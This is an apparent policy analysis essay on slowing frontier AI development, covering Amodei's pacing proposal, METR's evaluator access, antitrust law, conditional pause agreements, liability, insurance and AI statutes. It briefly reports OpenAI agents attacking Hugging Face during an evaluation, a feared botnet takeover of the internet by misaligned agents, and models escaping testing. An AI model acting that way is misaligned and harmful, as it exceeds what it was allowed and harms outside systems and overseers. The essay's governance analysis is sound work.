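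On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed limiting speed as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might attempt. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is his personal judgement and is not derived from a published estimate.

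Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He now expects that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, if labs spent it on alignment. By "pacing" he means taking enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm it, without halting training. He proposes three steps:

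1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

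Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of a new product but not from accidents during development, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

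The first step has gone furthest. On October 15 Anthropic said that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies.

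METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the contents, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). No other evaluator has this much access. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

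Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks do not choose their examiners. CNA also cites an earlier Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises both labs for letting evaluators in but concludes that neither is providing the full access it promised, because each has intellectual property to protect.

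Much less has happened on the other steps. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but not to limit their pace. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. By November Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a law, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

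The same essay describes one way a company's example can spread. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Recruitment can probably spread a practice that is easy to adopt, such as admitting six evaluators, but it is much less likely to persuade a rival to give up several months of progress.

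### The case against slowing down

*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that a responsible company can deal with its own faults, but it does not address Amodei's concern that the whole field may be moving too fast for anyone to find the faults in time.

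The fear of losing to China is a stronger objection, and Amodei shares it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers). The disagreement is largely about the size of the American lead. A slowdown that shortened the lead by six months would leave American labs ahead if the lead were 12 months, but not if it were three. Alberto, a commentator, thinks China is too far behind for this to matter, and thezvi, another commentator, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei assumes. A slowdown might also hold back Chinese labs that learn from American models.

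Protecting the lead makes the third step harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers. Officials in Beijing have little reason to accept a limit on speed from a government that is also trying to cut off their supply of chips.

Some critics read the essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing, and others think it asks for far too little. The company did have a commercial interest in looking careful, so outsiders have reason to check whether it keeps its promises. But that interest has no bearing on whether the field is moving too fast.

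### What competition law allows

According to the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. American antitrust law also makes it risky for companies to slow down together, because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, regardless of their purpose. They judge others by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition.

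*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) surveys the kinds of cooperation labs might want and the legal concerns they raise. Joint safety tests, accident reports, shared alignment methods and open technical standards are the easiest to defend legally, since they leave each lab free to decide what to build and when to sell it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Six large companies already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit.

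An agreement to delay products is much riskier because it restricts output, one of the main things antitrust law exists to prevent. Labs would also take a risk by exchanging release dates or plans for computing power, or by dividing up customers or research fields. A pause that begins only when a model fails a safety test is easier to justify than a general delay, but it still keeps products off the market.

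The uncertainty can itself discourage cooperation, even where a court would probably allow it. Until 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Anthropic asked regulators that year to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. There are several possible remedies:

- **Guidance.** The agencies could publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable cooperation. A group of labs can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. This is the quickest remedy, but it doesn't bind private parties who might sue.
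- **An exemption.** Felstead suggests that Congress could model a law on existing ones for sharing information and for joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already ensures that courts judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason. It was written for companies that do research together, though, and an agreement to do less research may not qualify.
- **A government convener.** Officials could call the labs together and supervise the agreement. Their informal approval would not be enough, since the Supreme Court rejected that defence in a case about oil companies in 1940. The Defense Production Act provides a firmer basis. It gives companies a defence for actions under a voluntary agreement that the government has formally approved, and the government used it for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

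An exemption could also protect an ordinary cartel, because companies that agree to delay better products can keep charging for the old ones. Gan would distinguish rules on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but says his model does not prove that an exemption would be harmless. The distinction is hard to maintain because slower research eventually delays products. A narrow exemption with an expiry date and a public record of what the labs agreed would limit the damage.

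### Drawing up a conditional agreement

A conditional agreement binds each lab only if its rivals are bound too. *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes an early design. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. They all resume once adequate safeguards are in place. In one version, a single auditor tests all the companies' models, which reduces the need for competitors to talk to one another.

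An agreement on speed would need four decisions. The numbers below are illustrations.

1. **What to measure.** An outsider must be able to check the quantity, and it must affect the pace. The share of computing power that goes to capability research is a candidate, but a moderate cap on it would buy little time. In Gan's model, halving the share from 50% to 25% delays arrival only from 18 months to 22, partly because the labs' total computing power doubles every six months. A cap on the number of operations would not loosen as the labs bought more chips. Either way, the agreement must define research carefully, or a lab could relabel it as product work.

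2. **Who verifies it.** Each lab should report to the same evaluator and not to its competitors, who could misuse the figures and might break the law by exchanging them. The evaluator would publish only whether each lab had kept within the cap. METR's arrangement with Anthropic would need to change for this purpose, because the company regards information about its computing power as commercially sensitive. The agreement should state that the evaluator may see all of it, and that no single lab can dismiss the evaluator.

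3. **When it takes effect.** A lab might sign now on the condition that the cap begins 30 days after every other named lab has signed. It then gives up nothing by going first, and the public can see who is holding out. The list should include any lab that could take the lead if the others slowed down. Lawyers should check even a public offer of this kind, since regulators may treat a proposal to hold back if rivals do the same as an invitation to collude.

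4. **What happens after a breach.** The penalty has to exceed what a lab could gain before anyone catches it. Suppose the prize is worth $300 billion and three labs are level. By Gan's odds, a breach that puts one lab three months ahead raises its chance of winning from 33.3% to 38.5%, which is worth about $15 billion. If the evaluator catches it after it has gained only one month, the breach is worth about $5 billion. Each lab could deposit a sum of that size with a third party and lose it if it cheated. The other labs could also be free to exceed the cap until they had caught up, which would remove the cheat's lead without ending the agreement.

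A false alarm could start the race again, so the evaluator should confirm a breach before anyone responds. If it checks three labs every month and accuses an innocent lab 2% of the time, the chance of at least one false accusation within a year is 52%. Requiring a second, independent check with the same error rate would cut that to about 1.4%.

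## Using liability, insurance and law

Liability, compulsory insurance and direct rules can raise the cost of an unsafe choice even for companies that have not agreed to any restraint, whereas an outside evaluator or a deposit can restrain only the labs that have agreed to one. Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Insurance replaces that uncertain payment with a yearly premium, and a direct rule requires a precaution whether or not anyone is harmed.

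### The limited-assets problem

Suppose a lab could spend $300 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. Society gains $500 million a year (0.05% of $1 trillion), so the precaution is worth its price. But if the lab can pay at most $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, it saves only $5 million a year, so it does not buy the precaution.

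Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than it can pay, because no court can take more than the firm has. Even a very rich company is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that the prospect of a government rescue limits a company's losses in much the same way.

A law could require the firm to carry $100 billion of insurance. If the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the precaution lowers the premium from $100 million to $50 million. Together with the $5 million from its own assets, the firm saves $55 million, far less than the $300 million the precaution costs. Closing the gap would take about $590 billion of cover, more than any insurer could pay out. Insurance works better when one precaution protects several customers. If the $300 million buys research that three labs can use, an insurer covering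 each lab for $100 billion saves $150 million.

Punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as a punishment, do not help after the disaster, because the firm has already lost everything. They can work if courts award them for smaller accidents with the same cause, as the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed. Suppose the precaution also halves the yearly chance of a $100 million accident, from 10% to 5%. The firm would buy it if each such accident cost the firm $5.9 billion, or 59 times the harm. But the US Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the compensation would bring the firm's total saving to only $55 million.

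A rule requiring a precaution can work even if the firm could not pay for the damage a disaster would cause. If the fine for skipping the precaution is $1.8 billion and the regulator would notice a quarter of the time, the expected fine is $450 million, so the firm will take the precaution if it costs less than that. But the regulator has to know in advance which precautions work, whereas under liability the company has to figure that out.

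### When insurers reduce risk and when they only price it

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge careful ones less, leave customers to bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover anyone who ignores a safety standard. It can also pay for safety research. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safer technology and rates how well cars survive crashes, which millions of separate drivers would have struggled to organise.

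An insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones can only set a price. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also cites insurers that undercharged for risk to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

There is good evidence that compulsory cover can work. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post bonds against environmental damage. About 5% of producers left the market at once. Most of them were small, and many had poor environmental records. Environmental outcomes improved sharply. However, in this case the state could already recognise a leaking well and knew roughly what it cost to clean up.

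In AI, insurers have the most room to reduce harm from rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes. They have less room with ordinary faults, because customers already punish those. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore recommends a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, with one specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual that they own together. Each lab would then have a financial reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their accidents. The mandate would forbid a lab from using a pure captive, which is an insurer that the lab owns and that covers no one else, because the lab would be paying premiums to itself.

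An arrangement like this is unlikely to form without legislation. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for an AI underwriting company, so he has a stake in the subject, though the company did not fund the research. He argues for a single insurer, contrary to the usual preference for competition, because rival insurers may relax their standards to attract customers.

AI labs currently have little insurance cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. With $300 million at stake, an insurer would save $150,000 a year from the precaution in the example above, too little to justify even a thorough inspection. Later that year, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

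### Lawsuits over social-media design

Liability has more effect when each harm is small enough for the company to pay for. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their platforms and failed to warn of the dangers. Duffy's *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, blamed the platforms for anxiety, a distorted view of her body and suicidal thoughts. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. It then awarded another $3 million in punitive damages, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July.

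Six million dollars is a negligible sum for Meta, but there are many similar claims. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites Bloomberg's count of about 9,800 pending cases against the four main companies, including an estimated 2,000 from school districts. If Meta paid $3.5 million in each of the other 7,800 cases, matching the average of the two teenagers' reported payments, the total would be about $27 billion. The real figure should be much lower, because some plaintiffs did not sue Meta and later cases may be weaker. Courts will also reject some claims. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, as Curley (2026) reports in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

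The companies have since avoided a second verdict in Los Angeles. Meta settled with both plaintiffs around the start of the next trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), and Snap settled during jury selection. YouTube and TikTok had settled earlier. Settling also limits what the public learns, because executives do not have to testify.

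The verdict ordered no change to either product. The changes that followed the wider litigation came about in three ways:

| Origin | Main changes | How firm they are |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by a New Mexico judge, August 2026 | 90 hours a month for under-18s, warnings, fewer notifications, limits on chatbots | Five years, in New Mexico only, with no deadline to begin; Meta said it would appeal |
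| Agreed by Meta with most states, August 2026 | Two hours a day and no use from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it; no counts of likes; optional feed without personalisation | Needs a court's approval, after which states can enforce it |
| Made by Meta without an order, from 2024 | Private accounts by default for teenagers and limits on who can contact them | Meta can reverse them unless a settlement or law requires them |

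New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, and compared the harm to pollution from a factory. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, on top of the $375 million a jury had ordered in March. But he said he could not order changes to the ranking algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that his reasons were the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

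The states obtained more by negotiating. Meta agreed to let teenagers turn off both autoplay and the personalised feed, and accepted a default limit of about 60 hours a month, which is stricter than the judge's 90. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, notes the objection that some of these terms would not survive constitutional scrutiny if a law or court imposed them. Reformers can therefore achieve more through a company's consent than through a victory at trial, though companies consent because of the threat of trial. Meta settled less than ten days into a trial that several states had brought.

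Even so, the settlement does little to change what the feed maximises. It permits infinite scroll, and it still allows engagement-based ranking for every teenager who does not switch it off. Very few people change such settings. The default time limit will probably matter more, because teenagers need a parent to lift it. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, adds that parents can make the unpersonalised feed compulsory for their children.

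Meta also protected itself against rivals. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that $12 billion of the payment is certain, while about $5 billion more depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent restrictions and comparable payments. If they do, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). PBS and EPIC mention only TikTok and YouTube in this condition. The states therefore have a financial incentive to pursue Meta's competitors. Labs might use a similar conditional agreement to slow down together, but in this case state officials negotiated the terms and a court can enforce them.

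Spread over ten years, the $12 billion that Meta is certain to pay is about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue each year. Florida rejected the deal as too small. Under the settlement, Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must jointly approve an auditor, who can inspect internal documents and data and report concerns to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

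By far the largest penalty in these cases was for misleading the public. The Korea Times reports that in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. A jury had decided that the company deceived people on Facebook about the privacy of their data and about how it dealt with hate speech. Meta plans to appeal. The earlier $375 million penalty was also for misrepresentation, about the safety of young users. Lawyers can often prove that a statement was false more easily than they can prove that a ranking formula caused someone's depression. Breaking a public promise about safety can therefore be expensive, although firms may respond by promising less.

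### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Plaintiffs have made similar arguments about design against AI companies. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

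The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. A year later it announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and said it used more than 2,000 signals to detect users under 18, according to DT Next's *Here’s What Is Changing for Teens on Instagram and Facebook*. State attorneys general have since also sued OpenAI. UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers’ mental health* describes a new case against Google over its Gemini chatbot in schools.

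No court had ordered Character.AI or OpenAI to make these changes. The timing suggests that the lawsuits sped them up, but the companies also faced bad publicity and hostile legislators, and OpenAI's own staff had been working on the problem. A change made to limit legal risk can still protect people, but the company may drop it once that risk has passed.

Orders about chatbots are rarer. Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with children in New Mexico (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Legislation can cover a whole class of products. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. OpenAI's safety researchers had earlier suggested something similar for long sessions, but the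 idea lapsed for months.

### What the AI statutes require

The main laws on frontier models deal mostly with plans, disclosure and incidents:

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
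| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model and its training data; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

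A firm with a turnover of $60 billion a year takes in $5 billion a month. California's maximum fine would equal about nine minutes of its revenue. The EU's would be $1.8 billion, or 11 days' revenue. If breaking the rule let the firm launch a month early and earn a full extra month's revenue, even the EU's largest fine would not deter it. This assumption overstates the gain, because most customers would have been paying for the older model anyway and revenue is not profit.

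The European Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which may be a greater threat than a fine. If the same firm earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, a ban on all its models would cost it more than the maximum fine after about six weeks.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models for a risk framework, evaluations and outside assessment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the act's duties bind every company that sells such models in the EU, so a company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance another way.

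No fines are publicly known under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models only in August 2026. An early dispute in California depends on the wording of a developer's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model.

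Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028. California also passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. The main weakness of the White House Accord is that each company picks its own auditor. Laws like these can fix that, but only if they specify who may serve as an auditor and who can dismiss one. Joint approval of the auditor, as in Meta's settlement, is one way to stop a company from choosing the most lenient candidate.

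Regulators can also use laws written long before AI. In September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. It has announced no findings. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include telling customers about a safety test that never took place. A first case often ends in an order without a fine, but breaking the order can lead to a large one. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order.

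### Objections to regulation

Rules can outlast the methods they were written for. If a 2025 law had required labs to monitor their models' written reasoning, it would have prescribed a check that newer models have already weakened. SB 53 avoids this by letting developers write their own frameworks and holding them to what they wrote. But a developer can write a vague framework, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests. A better rule may specify the result and let developers choose the method, for instance by requiring that monitoring catch 95% of staged break-ins.

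Compliance also costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but less than 0.01% from one that earns $60 billion. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But a small company that raises enough money for the computing power can then train a dangerous model without facing those duties.

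A company's threat to move abroad is most credible against limits on research. It is weaker against rules on sales. The EU's duties, for example, apply to models offered there wherever the developer trained them, so a company can avoid them only by giving up its EU customers. Some companies do this for a time, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld new models from Europe. Users in the region then avoid the product's risks but also lose access to the product.

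Paper compliance is harder to prevent. A company can hire an auditor, publish a framework and file reports on time without changing its launch decisions. Critics of the New Mexico order similarly complained that it left some of the most harmful features untouched, according to Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026). Regulators can reduce the problem by asking for evidence that is hard to fake, such as unannounced tests, records of delayed launches and the minutes of the meetings that approved them. If regulators don't ask, confidential audits make that failure harder for outsiders to notice.

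The best-founded economic warning is that strict safety rules cut profits, which may slow adoption or drive the provider of a model out of the market. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level raises investment in safety, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms that build products on the model. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, weak rules could reduce safety. That effect disappears in Tsoy's model, which adds competition between firms and bargaining over fees.

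The model covers only everyday errors, where losing a useful provider does real harm. For these, a legislator could start with a level that the better firms already meet and raise it on a published timetable, watching whether any provider leaves. A rule against catastrophe, however, may be right to drive out a lab that cannot afford the $300 million precaution in the first example, unless the lab's product brings public benefits greater than the expected harm. That harm is $1 billion (0.1% of $1 trillion) for each year the lab operates without the precaution.
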